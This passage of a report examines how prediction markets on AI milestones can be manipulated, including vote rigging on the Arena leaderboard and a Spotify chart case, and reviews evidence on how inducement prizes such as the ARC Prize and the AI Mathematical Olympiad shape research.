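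A common reassurance is that other traders will quickly undo a manipulator's trades for profit. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to have them buy Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy No until it fell by 5, or make no trade. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more at 60 days.

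The trades created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. Other traders narrowed it to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Because the assignment was random, differences between the markets are unlikely to explain the gap.

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected prices to recover faster. They attribute the slow recovery to traders treating the price itself as information. If a market moves from 40% to 45%, some traders infer that someone has information they lack, so they raise their own estimates instead of betting against the move. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent forecast, recovered 47% of the way in a week, compared with 23% for the others, though the difference was only weakly significant. Markets with an above-average number of traders recovered 33% of the way, compared with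 17% for the rest.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, then worth $2 in donations to charity. A price on an obscure AI question can evidently stay wrong for weeks because of one careless or mischievous trade. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a monthly contest on the top AI model, where traders have millions of dollars at stake.

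They repeated the test between December 2024 and February 2025 on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency traders could exchange for dollars. This time they moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The 8-point gap shrank substantially over six days, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but didn't close. Real money alone, at least in small amounts, doesn't seem to prevent price manipulation.

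For larger markets there are only simulations and guesses. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which one rich trader had a biased view. He could shift the price temporarily, roughly in proportion to his share of the market's money, and the shift lasted longer when other traders followed the price or learned slowly. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a 4-point move might last longer in a very large market than in a small one, because it would cost more to reverse and other traders might read such an expensive bet as a sign of inside knowledge.

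Even the suspicion of manipulation can make a market less useful. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) describes experiments in which managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Managers who merely suspected manipulation also chose worse policies, even if nobody had manipulated anything. A regulator who consulted prices in AI markets could likewise trust a false price or ignore a sound one.

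### Who could move an AI milestone

No publicly reported case appears to show anyone altering an AI milestone, or the source that reports it, to win a bet. Such a case could be hard to recognise, because launches slip and test scores vary for many ordinary reasons. The risk depends on who can change the result and how much the bet is worth to them.

An AI company has the most control over its own milestones but little to gain from betting on them. Polymarket's contest on the top AI company had a volume of $4.24 million in October 2026, so nobody could have collected more than that from the month's trades. All fifteen monthly contests had a combined volume of only about $200 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

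Suppose a company could raise its chance of finishing the month in first place from 40% to 90% by releasing a model a week early. If it held a million contracts, almost a quarter of October's volume, their expected value would rise by $500,000, before accounting for how its own orders affected the price. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to choose its release date for that amount, and it already has much stronger reasons to want first place, such as attracting customers and investors. A bet might matter more for a decision that costs the company very little, such as whether to describe a system as AGI.

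The four accounts that bet on the release of GPT-5.2 made over $13,000 between them, which would be trivial to OpenAI but could tempt one of its employees. One person is unlikely to make a model good enough to pass a hard test, but she might be able to delay a launch, choose a favourable setting for a test or influence which version of a model the company submits to a leaderboard. If a decision needs several people's approval, she would have to persuade or deceive her colleagues, which would be harder and make her more likely to get caught.

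A benchmark's author can decide a contract without changing any model. If a contract had paid out on GPT-6 Astra's "official score" on ARC-AGI-3, whoever chose which of its two very different scores was official would have decided who won the bet. The author can also choose whether to publish on 31 December or 2 January, and either date might be defensible. With c close to zero, even a few thousand contracts could make the choice profitable. A benchmark's sponsor can reduce this power by committing to a publication date and forbidding its staff to bet.

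People with no connection to AI can influence a result when the public supplies the data. Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, points out that a betting market can use a public ranking as its source without the consent or even the knowledge of the ranking's owner. Castle has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound, and it applies to rankings of AI models as well as music charts.

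### How many votes it takes to move Arena

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, to test whether dishonest voters could change its rankings. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's ranking.

That is a small number beside 1.7 million, but the test used old records, not the live site, which might have caught the votes. Moving a model up from the middle of the table may also be easier than putting it first, because a mid-table model may have several rivals within a point or two, whereas the leader can be far ahead. When the top two are nearly level, though, a few votes may be enough to matter, and a bettor would need the lead only at the hour when the exchange checks the leaderboard.

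Suppose getting the votes would cost a manipulator $5,000 and raise a model's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points. By the formula above, about 17,000 contracts would cover the cost. At 10 cents each, they would come to $1,700, a small order in a contest with several million dollars of trading. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an outside voter is a more plausible manipulator than the company whose model he supports, since influencing a few hundred votes costs far less than building a better model.

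Min and colleagues tried several defences and concluded that the problem needed more work. Arena's developers said in 2025 that they already blocked automated traffic, limited how fast a visitor could vote and looked for malicious users. They were also adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. These measures should make rigging harder, so the estimate of a few hundred votes may be out of date. A patient group of people would still be more difficult to detect than a program.

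Manipulating a leaderboard would also harm the companies and journalists who use its rankings. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models a similar problem in financial markets, where contracts settle on the price of an asset, such as a share, and traders can move that price by buying or selling the asset itself. In the model, manipulators gain at the expense of people who trade the contracts for ordinary reasons, and the asset's price becomes less informative. A leaderboard that bettors had learned to move would likewise become less informative.

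### The Spotify chart and the Kalshi contract

The nearest real example involved a music chart in the summer of 2026. Kalshi had a contract on which song would get the most Spotify streams in the United States in June. Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" had been in the top five of Spotify's daily American chart for weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit after suspicious Kalshi activity*. On Monday 29 June, its streams jumped by about 70% in a day, and it reached the top of the chart for the first time. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams, and the song dropped to fourth place.

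By then Kalshi had settled the contract using the inflated figures and paid the winners. The contract had drawn about $3 million in trading. The Next Web (2026) reports that traders had considered the result unlikely, so Yes contracts would have been cheap. Kalshi said it was investigating. Spotify said it did not believe the streams had come from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets*.

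Caleb Davies, a trader who uses streaming data to bet on the charts, was the first to flag the jump. He calculated that it had a one in 77 octillion chance of happening at random. That calculation assumes past daily changes are a good guide, but a song that suddenly becomes popular online can break the pattern without any manipulation. Spotify's decision to remove the streams is better evidence that something was wrong, since the company can see which accounts played the song.

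The odds and the removed streams don't show who was responsible. VICE's *Spotify and Kalshi Under Fire for Allegedly Tampering With Spotify’s Charts* noted in early July that nobody had confirmed traders were behind the bots. The contract gave bettors an obvious motive, but people also inflate streams to promote a song or collect royalties. Music Business Worldwide found no suggestion that Todd or his team was involved.

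A trader who lost money on the contract wrote in InGame that he had given Kalshi detailed evidence of manipulation before it settled the contract, and that Kalshi paid out within minutes of rejecting his warning. This is only his side of the dispute, and an exchange that paused whenever a losing trader complained would delay many settlements. But a two-day delay would have given Spotify enough time to correct the figures.

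Other settlement sources may also be vulnerable. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) covered a French inquiry into whether someone tampered with a weather instrument at a Paris airport because of a Polymarket bet.

Arena's leaderboard, like the Spotify chart, counts the choices of large numbers of strangers, and exchanges settle contracts on both soon after a deadline. A source at Spotify said the company planned to add more checks before publishing its charts. The timing of such checks is especially important for the AI contracts, because Kalshi's Arena terms ignore revisions made after a contract expires. If Arena corrected its ranking the next morning by removing a batch of false votes, the contract would still settle on the wrong model.

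## How a prize changes what researchers work on

The sponsor of an inducement prize openly pays people to influence whether a milestone is reached, whereas a trader who does so to win a bet has to hide it. The sponsor hopes people will drop other work to pursue the prize, but some may already have been working on the problem, so the sponsor may be paying for something that would have happened anyway.

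### Four ways a prize could redirect effort

Most obviously, a team choosing between two equally promising problems has a reason to pick the one with a $1 million prize. Publicity can also influence people who never enter, because a well-advertised contest gives engineers a reason to think that customers and investors may care about the problem.

An announced prize gives everyone the same measure of success. Car makers may disagree about what makes a car efficient, but if a sponsor offers $10 million for one that travels 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol, they can all see who is ahead.

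A prize sponsor pays for results, so people without the credentials to win a grant can also enter. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that runs prizes and so has an interest in showing that they work, reviewed the research on them. One study it reviewed covered 166 scientific problems that companies' own laboratories had failed to solve. When the companies opened the problems to outsiders, entrants solved about 30%, and people from other fields were the most likely to win. The companies chose which problems to post, so the success rate on hard problems in general could be much lower.

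### A contest between equal rivals

A simple model shows how much a prize should make people spend. Suppose n equally able teams compete for a prize V, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one team spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

The team should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Since the teams are identical, they all spend the same amount, and Y = (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

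x = V(n − 1)/n².

For a prize of $1 million, the results are:

| Number of rivals | Each team spends | Total spending | Each team's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

As more teams enter, each one spends less because it is less likely to win, but total spending rises towards $1 million. If nobody can build a working entry for less than $200,000, the sponsor would be better off with two teams that each spend that much than ten that each spend less. Some economists have even recommended having exactly two rivals, according to *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011).

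In the model, the teams' combined spending never exceeds the prize, but in real contests it often does. Karim Lakhani, one of the three economists, told Xconomy (2009) that people in most competitions "over-invest", which he attributed to their interest in status, learning and fun. They may also overestimate their chances. The model leaves out these factors, as well as uncertainty about which approach will work.

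### When more rivals help

Suppose two teams try different approaches to a problem, and each has a 10% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. If the sponsor admitted ten teams and each spent less, each team's chance might fall to 5%, but the chance of at least one success would rise to 40%. If each team's chance fell to 1.5%, the overall chance would be only 14%, and the sponsor would do better with two teams.

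Boudreau and colleagues tested this trade-off with data from TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. They examined 9,661 contests on 645 problems. TopCoder often gave the same problem to several groups of different sizes, which allowed a fair comparison. Scores generally fell as the number of rivals rose, but the best score fell less than the rest. The loss of effort outweighed the benefit of extra attempts on problems that drew on a single field, but larger groups produced better winning entries on problems that combined several fields.

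In a study of 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with random assignment, most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*). One explanation, from *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that extra entrants raise the best score a leading contestant expects to face, so she has to work harder to win.

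The way a sponsor divides the money can also change what entrants attempt. In an experiment that Challenge Works describes, Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons asked participants to design software for sharing medical equipment among small healthcare providers in Mexico. They randomly assigned people to compete either for a single prize of $15,000 or for ten prizes worth the same in total. About a third of each group submitted a proposal, and judges rated the two sets similarly for overall quality. But teams competing for the single prize produced proposals that the judges considered about 25% more novel, while individuals showed no such difference. Participants chose whether to join a team, so bolder people may have been more likely to join one.

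All these people had already signed up for a contest. The results are good evidence on how contest rules affect effort and risk-taking, but they can't show whether a prize would draw a researcher away from another subject.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The best evidence on how prizes change what researchers work on comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which ran contests for farm machinery at its annual shows. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. Each year the Society announced which types of machine it would reward at the next show and whether the prizes would be cash or medals. Its engineers tested reapers in the summer harvest and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough.

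From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle. One year covered tillage and drainage, the next growing and harvesting crops, and the third preparing crops for market and food for cattle. The Society set this cycle in 1855, so it could not have been following later trends in invention. If it had instead chosen types of machine that were already improving quickly, patents could have risen in the prize categories even if the prizes did nothing.

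For each category, Brunt and colleagues compared entries and patents in years with more or larger prizes to those in other years. They also counted patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, since inventors were unlikely to pay it for a worthless idea.

| Change in the announced prizes | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash | +7% | Under +1% | No clear effect |
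| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +16% | +23% |

The much larger estimated effects for medals than for cash come from an uneven comparison. The average contest offered less than one medal, so adding another was a bigger change than doubling the cash. Most of the medal effects also weaken after accounting for the cash offered in the same contests. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole period, so the estimates for gold are based on very few cases.

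The patent results also warrant some caution. Over the full century, the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years more because the schedule was fixed, and they suggest that longer notice gave inventors time to respond. Their argument is sensible, but an effect that appears in only one part of the data could be partly luck.

The evidence that cash was not the main attraction is stronger. A typical cash prize was worth about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, but raising their average value did not increase entries. Challenge Works' summary of the published study puts the increase at 33%, but on either figure inventors seem to have wanted the award more than the money. A winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers. The trials behind that approval cost about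 £2,000 a year by 1878, and a sponsor who awards medals without serious testing is unlikely to get the same response.

Brunt and colleagues also checked whether inventors had just moved from one type of machine to another. Of the 454 people who entered more than once during the rotation years, 95 changed category, but prizes had no measurable effect on the chance of changing. Gold medals were associated with more renewed patents among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the announcements which machines farmers wanted.

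Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their working paper that redirected effort could not explain the rise in patents. In the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they more cautiously attribute part of the rise to redirection. Redirected effort is a drawback for a government that wants more invention overall, but it is the purpose of the prize for a sponsor who wants researchers to work on one problem instead of another.

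Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some inventors may also have finished a machine and held it back until a prize was offered in its category. Patents would then rise in the prize year even though nobody had changed what they were working on.

The Society's search for a better harvesting machine shows how hard it can be to tell how much a prize contributed to an invention. In Philadelphia in 1876, its representative saw that Cyrus McCormick's American machines could already cut corn and bind it into sheaves. The Society offered a gold medal for such a machine, withheld it in 1877 because no entry worked well enough, and gave it to an improved McCormick machine in 1878. The medal may have hastened the improvements, but McCormick was already working on the problem before the contest.

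### Medals for work already done

Recognition can attract researchers even when nobody sets a target. At the 1851 exhibition in London's Crystal Palace, juries gave medals to inventions that exhibitors had already completed. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that American patenting in the winning technologies later rose by 40% compared with other exhibits, according to Challenge Works. They still found the increase when they checked for earlier trends in patenting. They also looked at technologies that had appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* and concluded that publicity was probably an important reason for the increase.

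A 2021 study of more than 400 scientific awards found that topics associated with a prize produced 40% more publications over the following decade than similar topics without one. The prizes may not have caused all of that difference, because juries try to pick promising work, which attracts researchers anyway. Matching the topics on their past growth reduces this problem, but it can't account for everything a well-informed jury knew about their prospects.

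### What the X Prizes induced

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation announced what became the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to send a reusable crewed spacecraft to the edge of space twice within two weeks. By the time a team won in 2004, 26 teams had together spent more than $100 million. Supporters of prizes often cite this ten-to-one ratio of spending to prize money as a sign of success.

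The contest model suggests that a high ratio of spending to prize money can also mean that the cash prompted little of the work. With 26 equal rivals, a $10 million prize should produce total spending of about $9.6 million. For the teams to spend $100 million, winning would have to be worth $104 million, with $94 million of that coming from contracts, fame or other rewards. If those rewards had been available without the prize, the teams would still have spent about $90 million.

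The main reply is that the other rewards depended on the contest. Luciano Kay, who studied the Ansari prize and a later contest for lunar landers, found that the prize money attracted the publicity teams wanted. Challenge Works reports that the Ansari winner secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon afterwards. A sponsor could reasonably claim credit for the attention the contest created, but not for all the demand for space tourism.

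Kay concluded that the Ansari prize sped up projects already under way. Eighteen of the 26 Ansari teams were unconventional entrants to the field. The lunar lander contest offered $2 million between 2006 and 2009, attracted an estimated $20 million of investment, and started work in an area where nobody had been active. These case studies are useful, but Kay had no matching set of space projects without a prize to compare them with.

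*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) examines the $10 million X Prize for an efficient car. The organisers could measure fuel economy, but they also wanted a car that people would buy and a factory could produce, and they struggled to write rules for this. Organisers often revise the rules during such contests. Each revision may bring the target closer to what the sponsor wants, but it also penalises teams that designed their entries for the old rules and may make the judges look biased.

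### Zorina Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan argued in *Inventing Prizes* that supporters of prizes rely on famous stories that may be misleading. The usual one is the British government's 1714 offer of up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of experiments. He then fought bitterly over the prize's conditions and had to wait until 1773 for part of the money.

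Khan argues more broadly that committees often gave awards in an arbitrary, biased and secretive way, while a patent left customers to decide what an invention was worth. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards by the Society of Arts in London between 1750 and 1850, and finds that inventors with something valuable to sell typically took out patents and ignored the prizes. *Going for Gold* (Khan, 2021) examines industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874. Prize winners came from more privileged backgrounds than patent holders in general, and the awards had no relation to an invention's commercial success.

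Supporters of prizes have reasonable answers to some criticisms. The Society of Arts initially refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. The Royal Agricultural Society let them have both, as most modern sponsors do. When inventors must choose, economists expect those with a profitable product to prefer a patent. In 2001, Steven Shavell and Tanguy van Ypersele proposed a system based on this choice, in which a moderate cash reward would appeal mainly to inventors whose work was useful but hard to profit from. If a sponsor wants something that customers won't pay for, poor sales don't show that the prize failed.

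The agricultural shows also suggest that careful rules can limit favouritism. The average winner lived 114 miles from the show, and some established manufacturers complained that the prizes stimulated too much competition. This is evidence against local bias, but it doesn't rule out bias in favour of wealthier inventors. Patents could exclude poorer people too, since an English patent in the mid-nineteenth century could cost £120 in total.

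Khan's criticism of juries is harder to answer. A field trial or a measured threshold leaves judges less room for favouritism, but sponsors can use one only if they know how to measure what they want.

### Whether the prize caused the work

A prize steers a team only if the team would have done something else without it. Suppose a project costs $2 million and would bring in $1.5 million from sales, while the team's best alternative would make a profit of $300,000. The project falls short of the alternative by

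$0.3 million + $2 million − $1.5 million = $0.8 million.

A $5 million prize that the team has a 20% chance of winning is worth $1 million to it on average, which is enough for it to choose the project over the alternative. If its chance of winning is only 10%, the prize is worth $500,000 and the team stays with the alternative. If sales would bring in $2.5 million, the team would do the project without any prize. The sponsor might still get the result sooner, but the prize would not change what the team works on.

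A prize therefore changes a team's choice of project only if it is large compared with the project's other returns and the team couldn't earn much more elsewhere. In the example, if the team's best alternative made $3 million, the project would fall $3.5 million short of it, and a prize worth $1 million on average would not change the team's choice. A $1 million prize is more likely to change the plans of a few graduate students than those of an AI company with a profitable product to improve. Publicity also has value, so a respected sponsor can sometimes influence researchers with a smaller prize.

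The sponsor must also be able to specify the target. When some qualities are hard to measure, letting winners keep their patents can help. In a model by Alberto Galasso and two colleagues, inventors have reason to meet the stated threshold to win the cash, and to improve the product in other ways to increase sales. Keeping the patent helps less when nobody would buy the result.

A large prize and a clear target can't guarantee a solution. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 for a fertiliser that was as good as Peruvian guano and would cost about £5 a ton. According to Nesta, a British innovation charity, nobody won.

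To find out whether a prize caused the work, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. The evaluator can look at what the entrants were doing before the announcement, what they gave up, and whether similar problems without a prize advanced at the same speed. Counting entrants or adding up their spending isn't enough. The evaluator also needs to track what researchers work on after the contest, because they may return to their old subjects once the money is gone.

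Rethink Priorities, a research group, found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation, although the money offered in large prizes had grown exponentially since 1970. In July 2026, Challenge Works still described the evidence on cause and effect as emerging, and the newest of the ten main papers in its review was from 2021.

The economist Heidi Williams has recommended that sponsors plan their evaluations from the start and consider field experiments. For example, a foundation could list 40 suitable problems, offer prizes for 20 chosen at random, and compare progress on the two groups several years later. It would have to track researchers who switched from the problems without prizes to those with them, since such moves would exaggerate how much new work the prizes created. The foundation would also have to leave half the problems it cared about without a prize, which may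 be one reason sponsors rarely run such experiments.

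## Prizes for AI capabilities and for AI safety

Nobody appears to have run that kind of randomised experiment on an AI prize. The evidence comes from individual contests and covers what the entrants were doing beforehand, which methods they produced, and how far companies that didn't enter got on the same problem.

### Chess and conversation

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a three-stage prize for computer chess in 1980, and Carnegie Mellon University ran it. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs won $5,000 in 1983, when their machine Belle became the first to reach master level. A group of Carnegie Mellon graduate students won $10,000 in 1989 for Deep Thought, which had played 25 games at close to grandmaster standard. The last stage offered $100,000 for beating the reigning world champion. Three IBM researchers won it after their machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in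 May 1997.

Chess already had ratings and a champion, so the Fredkin Prize could set clearer thresholds than most later AI prizes. But the prize doesn't seem to have prompted the research. Thompson and Condon began Belle in the 1970s, before the prize existed. IBM hired Deep Thought's main developers in 1989, paid for eight more years of work, and put up a $1.1 million purse for the 1997 match, eleven times Fredkin's top prize. Fredkin's smaller awards may have mattered more to graduate students.

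Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second on special chips. This disappointed researchers who had hoped chess would teach them how people think. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *Science* that year that computer chess researchers were like geneticists who had devoted themselves to racing fruit flies.

The Loebner Prize attracted harsher criticism. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered $100,000 and a gold medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person, but nobody won that award. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019 and also gave a small annual prize to the most convincing program, regardless of its quality.

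At the first Loebner Prize contest, each conversation kept to a single topic. Joseph Weintraub entered a program called PC Therapist and chose "whimsical conversation", a topic on which irrelevant replies would not reveal that it was a program. Five of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges took a human expert on Shakespeare for a computer because she seemed to know too much. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that real conversation was so far out of reach that an annual prize could only encourage tricks. He suggested that a flight prize in Leonardo da Vinci's day would have gone to whoever jumped with the best springs. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop the contest.

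Fredkin's $100,000 prize would be paid only when somebody earned it, while Loebner's annual prize always had to go to someone. The two largest recent AI contests combine these designs by guaranteeing modest sums to the best entries and reserving most of the money for reaching a fixed threshold.

### The ARC Prize

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet published the original set in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something it could not have prepared for, so every puzzle has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that every puzzle in the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two ordinary people.

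Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024. Entrants must publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and under the 2026 rules they must do so before they receive an official score on the private puzzles. Their programs run without an internet connection on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, so they cannot send the puzzles to ChatGPT or Claude.

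| Year | Puzzles | Winning score | Winner | Award for top score | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | the ARChitects | $25,000 | Unclaimed |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | NVARC | $25,000 | Unclaimed |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | Due 4 December | Due 4 December | $40,000 on ARC-AGI-3 | $700,000 on each set |

The score was lower in 2025 because the puzzles were harder. The 2026 prize amounts come from DEV Community, a site where programmers post articles. It lists the thresholds as 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

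ARC Prize (2024) reported that the record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the first year's contest. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, forfeited the award because it chose not to publish its code, as the rules required of winners. In 2025 it came third and published its code.

The condition also let contestants build on each other's work. Language models normally stop learning once they are released, but the winning programs of 2024 and 2025 kept training during the contest. For each new puzzle, they made many variants of the examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trained briefly on them before answering. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, started from the ARChitects' 2024 program and added many artificial puzzles. Its model had only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), according to NVIDIA. In 2026 another pair of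 entrants combined NVARC's program with one of their own that uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports that they reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

MindsAI was already using this technique, called test-time training, on the same puzzles before the prize began. The contest then helped spread it.

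The foundation also awards prizes for ideas, regardless of score. In 2025 it gave $87,500 to papers and $50,000 to top scores. The first paper prize, $50,000, went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The third prize went to Isaac Liao and Albert Gu for a system with 76,000 parameters that starts from random numbers for every puzzle, learns from that puzzle alone, and takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Neither system would be much use as a product, and an ordinary leaderboard would have drawn little attention to such unusual designs.

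Paper submissions rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, while the number of teams hardly changed, from 1,430 to 1,455. The paper awards may have drawn people in, although researchers were writing more about reasoning models anyway. Some people work on these puzzles for other reasons. Mithil Vakde trained a small network to score 44% on ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he doesn't list the prize money among his motives, but says the puzzles are few, easy for people, and cheap enough for "even poor AI researchers".

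The ARC-AGI-3 games, which reward players for solving them in few moves, are the newest part of the contest. ARC Prize (2026) awarded $37,500 to the three leading entries as of 30 June. The company Tufa Labs came first with a program that explores each game by writing and running Python code. All three entries used models that Alibaba or Google had released for anyone to download. Tufa found that its model did worse with handmade tools, and the third-placed entrant got his best result with most of his extra software switched off. Submissions closed on 2 November.

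### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, created a $10 million fund in late 2023 to encourage AI that can reason mathematically. The Oxford Mathematical Institute said at the time that $5 million would go to the first publicly shared model capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the rest to progress prizes.

Each progress contest sets 50 new problems on Kaggle. The answers are whole numbers, so a computer can mark them at once, while contestants at the real Olympiad have to write proofs. Winners must publish their code, methods, data and model parameters. In the first contest, about $254,000 of the $1.048 million pot was for the top five teams, according to Content Engine. The rest was for a team that solved at least 47 problems on each of two sets, the public leaderboard set and a private one.

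| Year | Best score | Team | First prize | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29/50 | Numina | $131,072 | A majority vote over 48 attempts |
| 2025 | 34/50 | NemoSkills | $262,000 | A model trained on 540,000 problems |
| 2026 | At least 46/50 on the public leaderboard in April | Leading entrant | About $270,000 | A downloaded model, used largely as it came |

The problems also became harder, from about national level in 2025 to international level in 2026, so the scores understate the improvement. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) explains a good part of that improvement. Nitarach entered the 2026 contest, which gave each program one H100 processor and five hours for all 50 problems, or about six minutes each. His program used OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b to generate eight solutions to each problem, then took a weighted vote.

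He then tried 23 changes, such as telling some of the eight attempts to work backwards or to start with small cases. None reliably helped, and few moved the score by more than three points. Replacing the model with OpenAI's smaller one, under the same limits, cut the average from 39.3 to 31.0. The biggest improvement available to him was a better model from a company that had not entered the contest. Clever techniques may still have helped others, since another entrant reached 46. The organisers found that gpt-oss-120b produced the right answer at least once in 20 attempts for about 45 or 46 of the problems, so a better way of choosing among its answers could have scored several points more than a simple vote.

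Luck also mattered. Nitarach's unchanged program scored anywhere from 34 to 42, and he put the chance of reaching 42 at 5.6% per run. Somebody who submitted it 42 times, as the rules allowed, would have had a

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁴² = 91%

chance of seeing a 42 at least once. The organisers' rule for the big progress prize guards against this. If a program has a 5.6% chance of reaching a threshold on one set of problems, and luck on the two sets is independent, it has only a 0.3% chance of reaching it on both in the same run.

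As of late 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has won the main prizes. In *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, Deleted User 968128 (2025) put the reward for a score of 47 out of 50 at $1,589,248. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement from the Japanese research institute NII, says that the 2026 round awarded over $2.5 million. Taken literally, that suggests someone won the reward for 47, because the awards for the top five would total only about half a million dollars. But "awarded" may mean "offered", and the total may include side contests, such as one on proofs.

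A public model may already be able to meet the $5 million threshold. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, after the July 2026 Olympiad, the investor Deedy Das said he had given the problems to four leading AI systems and that all scored full marks. One was Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But a private test on LinkedIn wouldn't qualify, because the launch terms also required the model to enter a contest that the organisers had approved. It is unclear whether anyone has claimed the money.

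### What companies scored without entering

At the end of 2025, anyone could compare contest entries with commercial models on the same kind of puzzle. The scores below come from ARC Prize (2025) and from Nitarach.

| Test | Best contest entry | Outside the contest |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle | 37.6%, at $2.20 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle | 54%, at about $31 (Gemini 3 Pro with software from the start-up Poetiq) |
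| AIMO problems, spring 2025 | 34/50 | 50/50, with enough computing (commercial models) |

Poetiq's result cost about 155 times as much per puzzle as NVARC's. The comparison on ARC-AGI-2 isn't exact, because the contest used a fully private set of puzzles and the foundation tested commercial models on a different set. Still, the contest clearly didn't produce the most capable systems, only the best cheap ones that people were willing to give away.

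In 2026 companies' models pulled much further ahead of contest entries. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, every leading model scored below 1% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness, in a run that cost $26,000, and 99.9% with another, in a run that cost $19,000. The most comparable contest result available is from a preview in the summer of 2025, which Tufa Labs won with 12.58% on three private games (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*).

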